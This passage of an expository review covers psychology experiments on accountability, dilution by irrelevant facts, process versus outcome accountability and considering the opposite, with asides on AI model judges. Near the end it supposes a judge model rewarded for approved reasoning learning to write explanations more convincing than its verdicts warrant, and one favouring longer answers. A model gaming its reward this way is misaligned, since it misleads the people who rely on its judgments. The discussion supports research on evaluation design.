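Participants who rated the policies straight away barely conformed, averaging 4.71 for a liberal audience and 4.67 for a conservative one, against 4.64 with no audience. This was surprising because, if people conform because it is the easiest thing to do, these participants should have conformed at least as much as those who wrote first. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants who wrote first had prepared for the conversation by imagining how their partner thinks, which brought the partner's arguments to mind, and had then taken those arguments as a guide to their own opinions. This resembles Wilson's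 explanation of the jam and poster results, in which people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply, except that here the audience influenced which reasons occurred to them.

The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. When the researchers adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each participant had listed, the audience's effect on opinions shrank but didn't disappear, so some of the shift may have been tact. Participants who wrote first also had more time to think before rating, and the experiment can't separate the effects of writing and extra time.

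It is also unclear how deep the changes went. Participants expected their partner to see their ratings, but the researchers had promised to keep their written thoughts confidential. Even so, the thoughts also leaned towards the audience. Participants expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts, compared with 0.78 for those with no audience. Such changes may not last. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own when the audience has gone. Unlike Wilson's group in the poster study, the researchers did not ask the 1989 participants for their opinions again later.

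The groups without an audience are more directly comparable to the jam and poster experiments, because some of these people gave reasons before judging and others didn't. Their average opinions were 4.80 and 4.64, so writing reasons privately beforehand changed the average very little. Individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, which wouldn't show up in the average. Many of them had also presumably argued about capital punishment before, whereas few people have settled opinions about particular jams.

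Expecting to disagree with the audience also mattered. Among participants with a liberal partner, those who took more conservative positions wrote more complex thoughts than those who took liberal ones. Liberals who expected to face a conservative showed no such increase. The researchers suggest that liberals felt less need to prepare for criticism because liberal opinions were normal in this group. If they are right, people criticise their own views partly because they feel outnumbered, and someone in the majority may not do so even for a listener who disagrees.

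### Complex thought and accurate judgment

A complex answer can be wrong. The scorers looked at how participants connected their considerations and ignored which side they took, so a participant could earn a high mark for defending a bad policy. An examiner who writes that a proof fails because it divides by zero would get a 1 for mentioning a single consideration, even though that consideration is enough. Another examiner could get a 3 for weighing the proof's elegance against its gaps, and still wrongly pass it.

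The marks for complexity also depended on who took part. In this mostly liberal group, a conservative thought usually qualified a liberal argument, so participants with more conservative thoughts tended to get higher marks. The number of liberal thoughts was almost unrelated to the marks. In a conservative group, the pattern might well reverse.

The 1989 experiment could not have tested accuracy, since there is no agreed right answer about capital punishment. Tetlock's earlier experiments are more useful here because some responses to their tasks are clearly mistakes.

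*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) describes a 1983 study of the *primacy effect*, in which people give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Students acted as jurors in a murder case and had two minutes to think about the evidence before recalling it. Students who didn't have to justify their verdict gave more weight to whatever came first. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify it were less influenced by the order and remembered more of the evidence.

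The researchers could call the primacy effect a mistake without knowing whether Mr Grey was guilty, because the same evidence should lead to the same verdict in any order. Like the swap test for model judges, this test checks only consistency, so jurors who aren't swayed by the order can still convict the wrong person.

Accountability also made people fairer to others in a 1985 experiment. People who read an essay tend to assume that its writer believes it, even if the writer had no choice about which side to argue. Participants who expected to justify their impressions made more allowance for this lack of choice.

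In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people made predictions about others' personalities, and those who were accountable, meaning they had to face someone's questions, were less *overconfident*. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 predictions but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 points. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accountable participants were less overconfident because they were more aware of how complicated other people's behaviour is. Making a task more important has been found to increase overconfidence, so the benefit of accountability apparently does not come simply from trying harder.

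Lower confidence is an improvement only if the person was already too confident. Our overconfident forecaster could close the gap between confidence and accuracy by claiming to be 70 per cent sure, without making any more correct predictions. In the experiments reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people were less confident on the trials where they had to justify how they reached a judgment, but they were no more accurate and used the same strategies.

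### The conditions for a benefit

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to find out when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think harder. It helps most when people learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and regard the audience as well informed and entitled to ask for their reasons.

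The murder case provides the best evidence on timing. According to *Psych Safety's Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, the benefit appeared only when people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Telling them after they had read the evidence but before they gave a verdict did not help. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. If it had only made them more cautious about what they said, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one. By the time a late warning came, the early evidence had already affected how they read the rest. If this explanation is right, telling examiners that they must explain their marks would do little good once they have read the scripts.

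Outside a laboratory, the condition that the audience's views be unknown usually isn't met. Staff know or can guess what their manager likes. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift towards what they think is the majority opinion without being aware of it. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had employees of advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate. It also raised their confidence whether or not they were right, the reverse of what Tetlock and Kim had found. The difference may be because the agency staff had a good idea of what their colleagues and clients wanted to hear.

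Respect for the audience should matter because people prepare for the objections they expect. They won't expect good ones from someone they consider a fool, so a fluent but bad argument will seem good enough. An audience with no right to ask for reasons may just cause resentment. But the audience doesn't have to be an expert. The participants in the 1989 experiment expected to talk to another participant, who had no authority over them and no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, and this was enough to make their thoughts more complex.

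Earlier commitment is a separate problem from late notice, though the two often occur together. Jurors who learn too late that they must explain themselves have only formed an impression, while people who have stated a position also have a reputation to protect. In a 1989 study, an audience led to more complex thinking in people who had not yet stated a position, but simpler thinking in those who had. Commitment can also build up over a series of decisions. University of Notre Dame research, reported in *Lab Manager's Workplace Bias Suppression Can Be Difficult to Sustain, Study Shows*, suggests that increasing accountability may be less effective once a person has already indulged a bias. Reviews that an organisation adds after noticing a run of biased decisions may therefore work less well.

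Much ordinary accountability doesn't meet these conditions. In a typical annual review, for example, an employee explains decisions made months ago to a manager whose preferences are well known. Tetlock said in the interview with Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

### Later evidence from regulators and judges

A more recent review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans, 2019), is more favorable. It covered 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and found many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave. The two reviews may conflict less than they seem to. Experimenters can choose an audience whose views are unknown to participants and tell them about it before they see the evidence, so experiments are likely to meet the conditions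 more often than workplaces do. Also, the 2019 review's most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide, which is a sign of effort but doesn't guarantee a better decision.

The evidence in the review was also narrow. About 83 per cent of the research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students. Accountability had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals. Students may be more eager to please an experimenter, or professionals may already do some of what accountability encourages.

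Schillemans, who co-wrote the review, therefore adapted the Mr Grey experiment for professionals, replacing the murder with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of information, nine pointing to mismanagement and nine against it, with limited time and no notes. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating with everything relevant they could remember. Some participants read all the incriminating evidence last, others read all the favourable evidence last, and the rest read the two kinds mixed together.

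The experiment began with 86 public policy students and 77 regulatory professionals. Students made twice as many mistakes on average as professionals when recalling the evidence. Only 8 per cent of students made none, compared with almost half of the professionals. But both groups judged the executive more harshly when the incriminating evidence came last, and the effect was, if anything, slightly larger among the professionals.

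This is a *recency effect*, the opposite of what Tetlock found in 1983. The results probably differ because Tetlock's jurors had two minutes to reflect, whereas these participants judged immediately, with the last few items fresh in their minds. In both versions, the order of the evidence affected people's verdicts, although it should not have.

Accountability made no difference to either group. Debriefings revealed that some participants had missed or disregarded the sentence telling them that someone would assess their judgments. Schillemans then repeated the experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals, who expected to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors in the same workshop. This time accountability worked, at least partly. Accountable participants correctly recalled more of the evidence (p = .008) and made fewer mistakes (p = .027).

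It is plausible that the earlier version failed because participants missed the instruction, but the new version changed the participants and the audience as well as the strength of the message, so it is hard to say which change mattered. If this explanation is right, a line in the paperwork saying that someone may review a decision could have no effect on the people who make it.

Even in the stronger version, expecting to explain a judgment improved the professionals' grasp of the facts but did not detectably change how they put the facts together. Schillemans distinguished participants who explained how they had weighed the evidence on both sides from those who just listed points, often as bullets, and the accountable professionals were not significantly more likely to explain. This is the study's closest measure to the complexity that increased in 1989 when people faced an unknown audience.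 Sorting answers into two styles may be too crude to detect a small change, and judges and lawyers may have writing habits that one workshop won't change. The article's abstract also lists an absence of recency bias among the benefits of accountability, but the results section reports no test of whether the order of the evidence influenced accountable professionals less.

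## When accountability makes judgment worse

People who expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know tend to consider more of the evidence. This helped the jurors in the Mr Grey case, who had been relying too much on whatever they read first. But considering more evidence should make judgment worse when most of it is irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested this prediction in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*.

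In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant facts weaken people's predictions. People made strong predictions about a student's grades when they knew only how many hours he studied. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

### Four useless facts

Suppose Robert studies 31 hours a week, which suggests a grade average of 3.7 at a university where the typical student has 3.0. Someone predicting his grades then learns that he is honest and cheerful, plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and has never dated anyone for longer than two months. If she treats each of these four facts as evidence that his grades are average and weights all five facts equally, she predicts (3.7 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0) ÷ 5 = 3.14.

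A fact unrelated to Robert's grades is no reason to predict that they are closer to average. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, a fact changes the odds only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose the hours Robert studies make the odds 4 to 1 that he is a top student. If 30 per cent of hard-working students play tennis, whether or not they are top students, then learning that he plays multiplies the odds by 30 ÷ 30, or 1, and leaves them at 4 to 1. Three more facts of the same kind wouldn't change the odds either, so the prediction should stay at 3.7.

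Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict Robert's grades and to judge how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. Some students received only relevant facts. Robert studied either 31 hours a week or 3. David either had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a school. Others received these facts plus four irrelevant ones (for example, David had an IQ of 110 and had hurt his back skiing), more facts that supported the original ones, or facts that contradicted them.

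Half the students believed nobody could trace their answers to them. The other half knew, before they saw any evidence, that they would be interviewed on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. Both groups spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before each prediction, so any difference between them came from the expected interview, not the writing.

The researchers had asked other students to rate the facts in advance, and treated a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80 per cent of those students considered it useless for the prediction. They also told participants that they didn't have to use the information. If participants had no useful information, the instructions were to predict a 3.0 for Robert, or choose the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David.

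The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and those two neutral answers. A larger number means more extreme predictions in either direction.

| Facts received | Robert's grades, no interview | Robert's grades, interview | David's risk, no interview | David's risk, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
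| Relevant and contradictory | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Relevant and supporting | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance for Robert by a little under half when students expected no interview, and by more than four-fifths when they expected one. For David, the reductions were about two-fifths and four-fifths. The extra dilution was statistically significant in both cases, though not by much (p < .05), and each figure in the table is an average of only 20 students. The same students judged Robert and David, so the second result is not an independent replication of the first.

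Giving equal weight to all five facts about Robert would have cut the accountable students' distance from 0.62 to 0.12, almost exactly what happened. The match is probably a coincidence, because equal weighting doesn't fit the result for David, who was described with two relevant facts and four irrelevant ones. It would have cut the distance from 2.55 to 0.85, but the distance fell to 0.45. In addition, most students in a separate group told the researchers that the irrelevant facts were not signs of an average person.

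Tetlock and Boettger preferred an explanation based on resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week closely matches most people's idea of someone who gets poor grades. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, he seems less like that type, and poor grades seem less likely.

### Mere caution or wider use of information

When the accountable students had only relevant facts, their predictions were no more moderate than the other students'. With supporting facts, their predictions were more extreme, by a full point in David's case. This suggests they weren't simply avoiding extreme answers because these are harder to defend in an interview, since that would have moved their predictions closer to neutral whatever facts they received. Expecting an interview did make them report slightly less confidence in their predictions.

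The accountable students, who expected an interview, used more of the information they were given but were worse at telling whether it was useful. Their predictions about David were only 0.20 points less extreme after contradictory facts than after irrelevant ones, compared with 1.30 points among students who expected no interview. If accountability had made them choosier about evidence, the difference would have been larger, because they would have resisted the irrelevant facts while still responding to the contradictory ones.

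The students' written thoughts suggest why. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third decided that someone who plays sports must have a lot of energy, which would help his grades. People who look for a meaning in every fact will find some meanings that go against the strongest evidence, and these would pull their predictions back towards the middle. As in the jam experiment, people seem to have believed the reasons they came up with.

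Tetlock and Boettger scored these thoughts for integrative complexity, the measure used in the experiment on capital punishment and other political issues. With irrelevant facts, expecting an interview raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.10 for Robert and from 1.60 to 2.10 for David. Students with higher scores made more moderate predictions (r = −.46 for both Robert and David). With supporting facts, students with higher scores made slightly more extreme predictions, if anything. But complexity explains only part of the effect. When the researchers adjusted for it, accountability's correlation with moderate predictions fell from .36 to .21 for Robert and from .35 to .23 for David. Students who expected no interview also diluted their predictions, and how much they did so had little to do with how complex their thoughts were.

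In Tetlock and Kim's study of personality predictions, more complex thinking had made people less overconfident. Here it made them underconfident in a good piece of evidence. So whether complex thinking helps depends on how much of the information is worth using, and the person judging may not know that.

### Whether dilution is a mistake

Tetlock and Boettger defended their participants by arguing that people in ordinary conversation don't mention things unrelated to the subject. If a researcher asks about Robert's grades and mentions his tennis, participants can reasonably assume that the tennis matters. They have even more reason to assume so if they expect to discuss the evidence with the researchers, particularly when the interview is about what kinds of information people use.

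This may well account for part of the effect. It is harder to apply to experiments with marbles drawn from a bag, where probability theory gives the right answer and people still dilute their predictions. The defence also would not help an employer whose applicants fill their letters with irrelevant achievements. The employer would be right that the applicants included them for a reason, but the reason would not be that the achievements predict job performance.

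Tetlock and Boettger expected no dilution from facts that nobody could connect to the prediction, such as methane storms on Jupiter. Dilution should therefore be worst with useless facts that are easy to connect to the prediction.

An irrelevant sentence that changes a model judge's verdict, such as the one about volunteering at an animal shelter, shows bias but not necessarily dilution. A flattering sentence should raise the scores of good and bad answers alike, whereas dilution would lower the scores of good answers and raise those of bad ones. Researchers could test for dilution by having a judge score answers with one decisive merit or fault, then adding several neutral facts and checking whether the scores move towards the middle of the scale.

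### Answering for the method or the result

The students who judged Robert and David expected to discuss how they had judged, but not to find out whether they were right. This is close to *process accountability*, in which people have to answer for how they reached a judgment, rather than *outcome accountability*, in which they have to answer for how accurate it was. For example, a fund manager under process accountability has to explain why she chose certain shares even if they did well, while one under outcome accountability is judged only on her returns.

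Process accountability has usually done better than outcome accountability in laboratory comparisons. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list several of its benefits, including less money wasted on failing projects and a more thorough search for information. They also cite an exception from 2006, in which people under process accountability fell for the *decoy effect*. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a cheap phone and an expensive one with a longer battery life. The shop adds a third phone that costs as much as the expensive one but has a worse battery. The shopper now has an easy argument for the expensive phone, because it has a better battery than another phone at the same price. If she has to justify her choice, that argument may lead her to pick it.

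In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) argued that the advantage of process accountability depends on how the clues in a task combine. In the first of their three experiments, 131 students learned to predict, from 0 to 8, how popular mobile phones were among elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one.

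Students under process accountability expected an interview and a score for how well they justified their method. Those under outcome accountability expected a score for accuracy alone. Both groups signed a form allowing the researchers to show the students' scores to other participants and instructors.

De Langhe's doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, which includes the article, gives the formulas for the phones' popularity. For some students, each phone's popularity started at 1 point and rose by 3 points for the first feature, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. For the others, the researchers took this total, *T*, and calculated popularity as 7 − ⅔(*T* − 4)², which makes phones with totals near 4 the most popular. In both versions they added a small random amount, which the table leaves out.

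| Features present | Popularity when features add up | Popularity when features interact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 4 | 7 |
| Second and third | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 7 | 1 |

When the features' effects simply add up, the second and third together raise any phone's popularity by 3 points. When the features interact, the same pair raises popularity from 1 to 7 on a phone without the first feature but lowers it from 7 to 1 on a phone that has it, so whether the third feature is good or bad depends on the phone's other features.

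People can learn such a task in two ways. They can work out what each feature is worth and add up the values, which psychologists call cue abstraction. Or they can remember particular phones and predict that a similar phone will be about as popular, which psychologists call exemplar memory. Remembering phones works in both versions of the task, but adding up values works only in the first. De Langhe and colleagues expected process accountability to encourage people to add up values, because earlier studies had linked this kind of accountability to more effortful and systematic thinking.

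Students under process accountability made smaller errors than those under outcome accountability when the features' effects added up, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the features interacted (p > .61). A second experiment with 87 students produced the same pattern. On a popularity scale from 0 to 10, the typical error in the additive task was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. The advantage was mostly among students who did badly on a test of abstract reasoning. Students who did well on it were about equally accurate under either kind of accountability, perhaps because they looked for rules without being prompted.

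The third experiment used only an additive task, with four features and 86 students, and the typical errors were 1.38 and 1.71. To find out how students made their predictions, the researchers fitted two models to each student's answers, one that added up feature values and one that relied on remembered phones. They then checked how well each model predicted the student's answers about phones the student had not seen before. Among students who said they were less inclined to think analytically, the adding model fitted better under process accountability, and this statistically accounted for their smaller errors. The kind of accountability made no detectable difference to how well the memory model fitted.

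Someone marking answers can run into a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a correct answer deserves 6 points, or 8 if it is also brief, and a wrong answer deserves 0 however short it is. A marker who adds up merits will give a brief wrong answer 2 points for brevity. She will still rank it below every correct answer, so adding is of some use here, whereas it was useless for the phones. But between two wrong answers, she will prefer the shorter one, even though brevity adds no value to a wrong answer.

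De Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability loses its advantage in tasks where features interact, but they did not find that it does harm. Patil and colleagues describe the same experiments as showing that outcome accountability improved performance in such tasks, but the differences were too small to support this.

### Better than what?

All three phone experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability, and none included a group with no accountability. So the results can't show whether process accountability helped people or outcome accountability harmed them.

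Some evidence suggests that outcome accountability makes judgment worse. In the earlier experiments where justifying a judgment made people less confident but no more accurate, participants estimated how poisonous bugs were from features such as leg length and number of spots. Justifying some of their estimates did not help people when the features' effects added up, and did not hurt them when the effects multiplied. If process accountability is no better than no accountability in an additive task, the students in the phone experiments who answered for their accuracy may have done worse than they would have with no accountability.

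But people in the bug experiments justified only 20 of their 250 estimates during training, which may have been too few to change how they approached the task. Everyone also earned money for accuracy, so even those who justified nothing were under a mild form of outcome accountability.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found something similar in 1996, in two experiments on probability judgments. According to Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, people under process accountability were more accurate than people under outcome accountability. They were not detectably more accurate overall than people who were not accountable, but process accountability improved their calibration in the first experiment and their discrimination in the second. Good *calibration* means that things a person calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and good *discrimination* means that she gives higher probabilities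 to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

People under process accountability in these experiments also used irrelevant information more often, as Tetlock and Boettger's results would predict. This might explain why the improvements in calibration and discrimination did not produce a clear gain in accuracy.

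### Ten months of forecasting

In 2017, Chang and colleagues published a much longer experiment whose results favoured outcome accountability. It was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could update their forecasts until each question closed.

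After the same 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, participants were randomly assigned to three kinds of accountability. One group was accountable only for accuracy, another only for process, and a hybrid group equally for both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of a participant's written justifications. The other half came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources.

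Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible result. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, her score is (1 − .75)² + (0 − .25)² = .125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores .50.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group scored .28, the hybrid group .30 and the process group .33. On a yes-or-no question, a score of .28 is like giving about a 63 per cent chance to whatever actually happened, and .33 is like giving it about 59 per cent. The gap was less clear for individual forecasters. It was barely significant by the Brier score, and not significant when the researchers measured errors without squaring them. It was larger on questions that appeared later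 in the season.

People with no accountability did worst, at .41, but they had joined the tournament separately and received no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor result, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy did about as well as trained ones (.27 against .28). The people with no accountability may still have differed from the main groups in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between process and outcome accountability.

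The process group also received less useful feedback. Members of the outcome group got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group could see what had happened, but they were scored on their process and got no detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better information about its mistakes. In practice, accountability for outcomes usually comes with this information, because an organisation has to measure results to judge people by them.

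### Why the task matters

In the phone experiments, the rule relating features to popularity never changed. When the features' effects added up, one method was both good and easy to explain, so it made sense to encourage people to use it. By contrast, nobody knows the best method for forecasting political events, and a method that worked in September may fail in March. People held accountable for their accuracy have more reason to drop a method that has stopped working than people held accountable for following good practice.

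That freedom is harmful when a good rule is already available. De Langhe describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them that they would be right 70 per cent of the time if they guessed "honours" for anyone with at least two As. People whose rewards depended on accuracy were more likely to abandon the rule, and they did worse. Suppose someone follows the rule for 80 students and goes against it for 20, hoping to avoid its mistakes, but the grades don't show which students are exceptions. She should get 56 of the 80 right and only 6 of the 20, a total of 62 instead of 70.

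The two literatures also differ in what "process" means. As Patil and colleagues point out, most laboratory studies don't tell people what a good process would be. Participants have to prepare for any objection, much like people facing an audience whose views they don't know. Organisations usually have established procedures, so an employee can satisfy her manager by following them, whether or not they work. The forecasting tournament was somewhere in between, because it gave forecasters guidelines but let them decide which ones suited a question. In a separate laboratory task, *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found that process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules.

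There is little direct support for another common explanation, that answering for results is stressful and stress harms thinking. Sluga found only one study in this literature that had measured stress, and stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability. Sluga also found almost no independent replications, so any explanation of why process accountability leads to better judgment in the laboratory should be treated with caution.

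Patil and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have biased the comparison between process and outcome accountability. Researchers typically invited people in the process groups to explain their thinking in an interview, which treats them as having something to contribute. People in the outcome groups often just received a score. If feeling respected makes people try harder, this difference in treatment may explain some of the benefit credited to process accountability.

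### Rewarding a judge's reasoning or its verdict

Developers who train a model judge have a similar choice between rewarding verdicts that match a label, which resembles outcome accountability, and rewarding reasoning that a person or another model approves of, which resembles process accountability. The experiments on people suggest the hypothesis that rewarding the reasoning should help most when the developers already know a good method and the criteria can be scored separately and added together. Rewarding the verdict should do at least as well when one criterion changes the value of another, or when nobody knows the best method.

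The forecasting tournament also suggests a risk in rewarding the reasoning. Other forecasters changed their own predictions 10.6 per cent of the time after reading a justification from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. These changes improved their predictions by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. The process group had learned to write more persuasive explanations, though its own forecasts were less accurate. This is not very surprising, because part of its score depended on how useful readers found the explanations. A model judge rewarded for reasoning that a grader likes might similarly learn to write explanations that are more convincing than the accuracy of its verdicts warrants.

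Rewarding only the verdict also has a weakness, because a judge that always chooses the longer answer is rewarded whenever that answer is better. A grader who reads the reasoning might notice this habit, but only if it shows in the reasoning.

The comparison with people is loose. A person under process accountability changes how she thinks because she expects an interview, whereas training changes a model after it has produced an answer, by making rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of the same judge, one on each kind of reward, and comparing their accuracy on tasks where the criteria combine additively and tasks where they interact.

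## Considering the opposite

People who don't know what their audience thinks tend to look for objections to their own view before committing to it, but only under fairly special conditions. A simpler method is to ask them for objections directly, or to have them imagine that the facts had turned out the other way. Both ways of considering the opposite have a better record of improving judgment than asking people for whatever reasons occur to them, though they can also have no effect or make a judgment worse.

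### Imagining the opposite result

People with strong opinions tend to believe studies that support their views and find fault with studies that don't, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence about whether it prevents murders. Both supporting and opposing evidence strengthened the views people already held.

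In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the experiment with two different instructions. They asked some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing the evidence "in a fair and impartial manner". They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have given "the same high or low evaluations" if exactly the same study had "produced results on the other side of the issue".

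According to Stafford, people who tried to be fair were just as biased as those in the original experiment. People who imagined the opposite result did not rate studies more highly for agreeing with them, and their views did not become more extreme.

An example shows why the second instruction could work where the first did not. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study that found more murders in states with it than in neighbouring states without it. She objects that the states might also differ in other ways, such as poverty. The objection is a good one, so if she asks herself whether she is being fair, she will probably think she is. But she might not have raised it if the study had found fewer murders in the states with the death penalty. She has to imagine that result to notice this, and a request to be fair doesn't tell her to imagine it.

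Stafford goes a little too far in taking the experiment as evidence that people want the truth and lack only a method for finding it. A participant might badly want the studies to favour her side and still be unable to keep up a double standard once she has noticed it. The experiment does show that asking people to be fair wasn't enough. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, because the request to be fair made the researchers' wishes more obvious than the instruction to consider the opposite did, but had less effect.

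In their second experiment, Lord and colleagues studied how people test an impression of someone's personality. Someone who suspects that a stranger is an extravert might ask what he does to liven up a party. Almost anyone can think of an answer, which will then seem to confirm the suspicion. Asking when he prefers to be alone would give him more chance to show that the suspicion is wrong. Here too, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair.

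In both experiments, which had 150 participants altogether, the researchers also changed the materials to make the opposite possibility more noticeable, without telling people to consider it. This worked too, so the instruction probably helps by bringing that possibility to mind rather than by making people try harder.

Outside an experiment, people have to remember to consider the opposite on their own. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied games that warn players about biases and give them practice and personal feedback. People who had played them later made better decisions in a business case, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence confirming their first idea. The habit can therefore carry over to new problems, but the games involved much more than a single instruction to consider the opposite.

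### Reasons for and reasons against

Lord and colleagues asked participants to imagine different evidence, not to argue against themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already tested whether arguing against oneself reduces overconfidence. They asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50 to 100 per cent.

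In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions this way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they listed in a table all the reasons they could find for and against both possibilities. Without the table, their average confidence was 72.0 per cent and they got 62.9 per cent right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With the table, their confidence was 69.7 per cent and they got 66.9 per cent right, which reduced their overconfidence to 2.8 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers was not.

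Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200 people to find out which reasons had helped. Participants chose an answer, then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, and then stated their confidence. All of them also answered some questions without writing reasons.

| Reason written | Overconfidence (points), no reasons | Overconfidence (points), with reasons | Calibration gap (points), no reasons | Calibration gap (points), with reasons |
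|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 9.8 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Against the chosen answer | 7.4 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

Overconfidence is an average, so someone who is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others can have an overconfidence of zero. Such errors don't cancel out in the calibration gap, which is the typical distance between how sure people said they were and how often they were right. It is the square root of the researchers' calibration score.

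Writing a reason for the chosen answer made almost no difference. This also takes effort, so effort alone can't explain the benefit in the first experiment. People had presumably thought of these reasons already. That may also be why the reasons did no harm, whereas analysing reasons changed students' preferences among jams and posters. Someone who answers "ancient Rome" is already relying on what she remembers about the Sabines, but a student who likes a jam may not have been relying on anything she could put into words.

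Only the people who wrote just a reason against their answer had a significantly smaller calibration gap, and Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gap shrank by at least as much among people who wrote one reason of each kind, though their improvement was not statistically significant. But Koriat and colleagues also tested 44 more people who wrote one reason for each possible answer before choosing, and this group did not improve. When people wrote both kinds of reason, the one against their answer often only qualified the one in favour.

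People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers left out 11 of the 66 people assigned to do so because they wrote mostly reasons in favour. Including them did not change the conclusion.

Even people who wrote down good reasons against an answer gave them little weight. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each reason they wrote. Their confidence in an answer correlated .66 with the strength of the first reason for it, but about zero with the strength of the first reason against it. Having to look for objections seems to have lowered their confidence in general, but not by more when the objections were stronger. A list of pros and cons can therefore look balanced even when its writer has used only one side of it.

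Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, two of the three researchers, later suggested with MacGregor in *Categorical Confidence* (1983) that the few successful remedies for overconfidence may simply have told people which way to move their answers. A request for reasons against an answer could be a hint to sound less sure. This might explain the first experiment, where the reliable change was a fall in confidence. It fits the second less well, because average confidence fell by less than a point among people who wrote a reason against their answer. A good test would be to try the exercise on people who are underconfident, since a mere hint would lower their confidence further.

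### Arguing against a number

In *anchoring*, people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune. People who saw 65 then estimated 45 per cent on average, while those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent.

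In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) explain this by what the number brings to mind. Suppose someone has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. She checks whether 40,000 could be right and thinks of Mercedes and BMWs, which cost even more. When she then makes her own estimate, she is still thinking mostly of expensive cars, so her estimate is too high.

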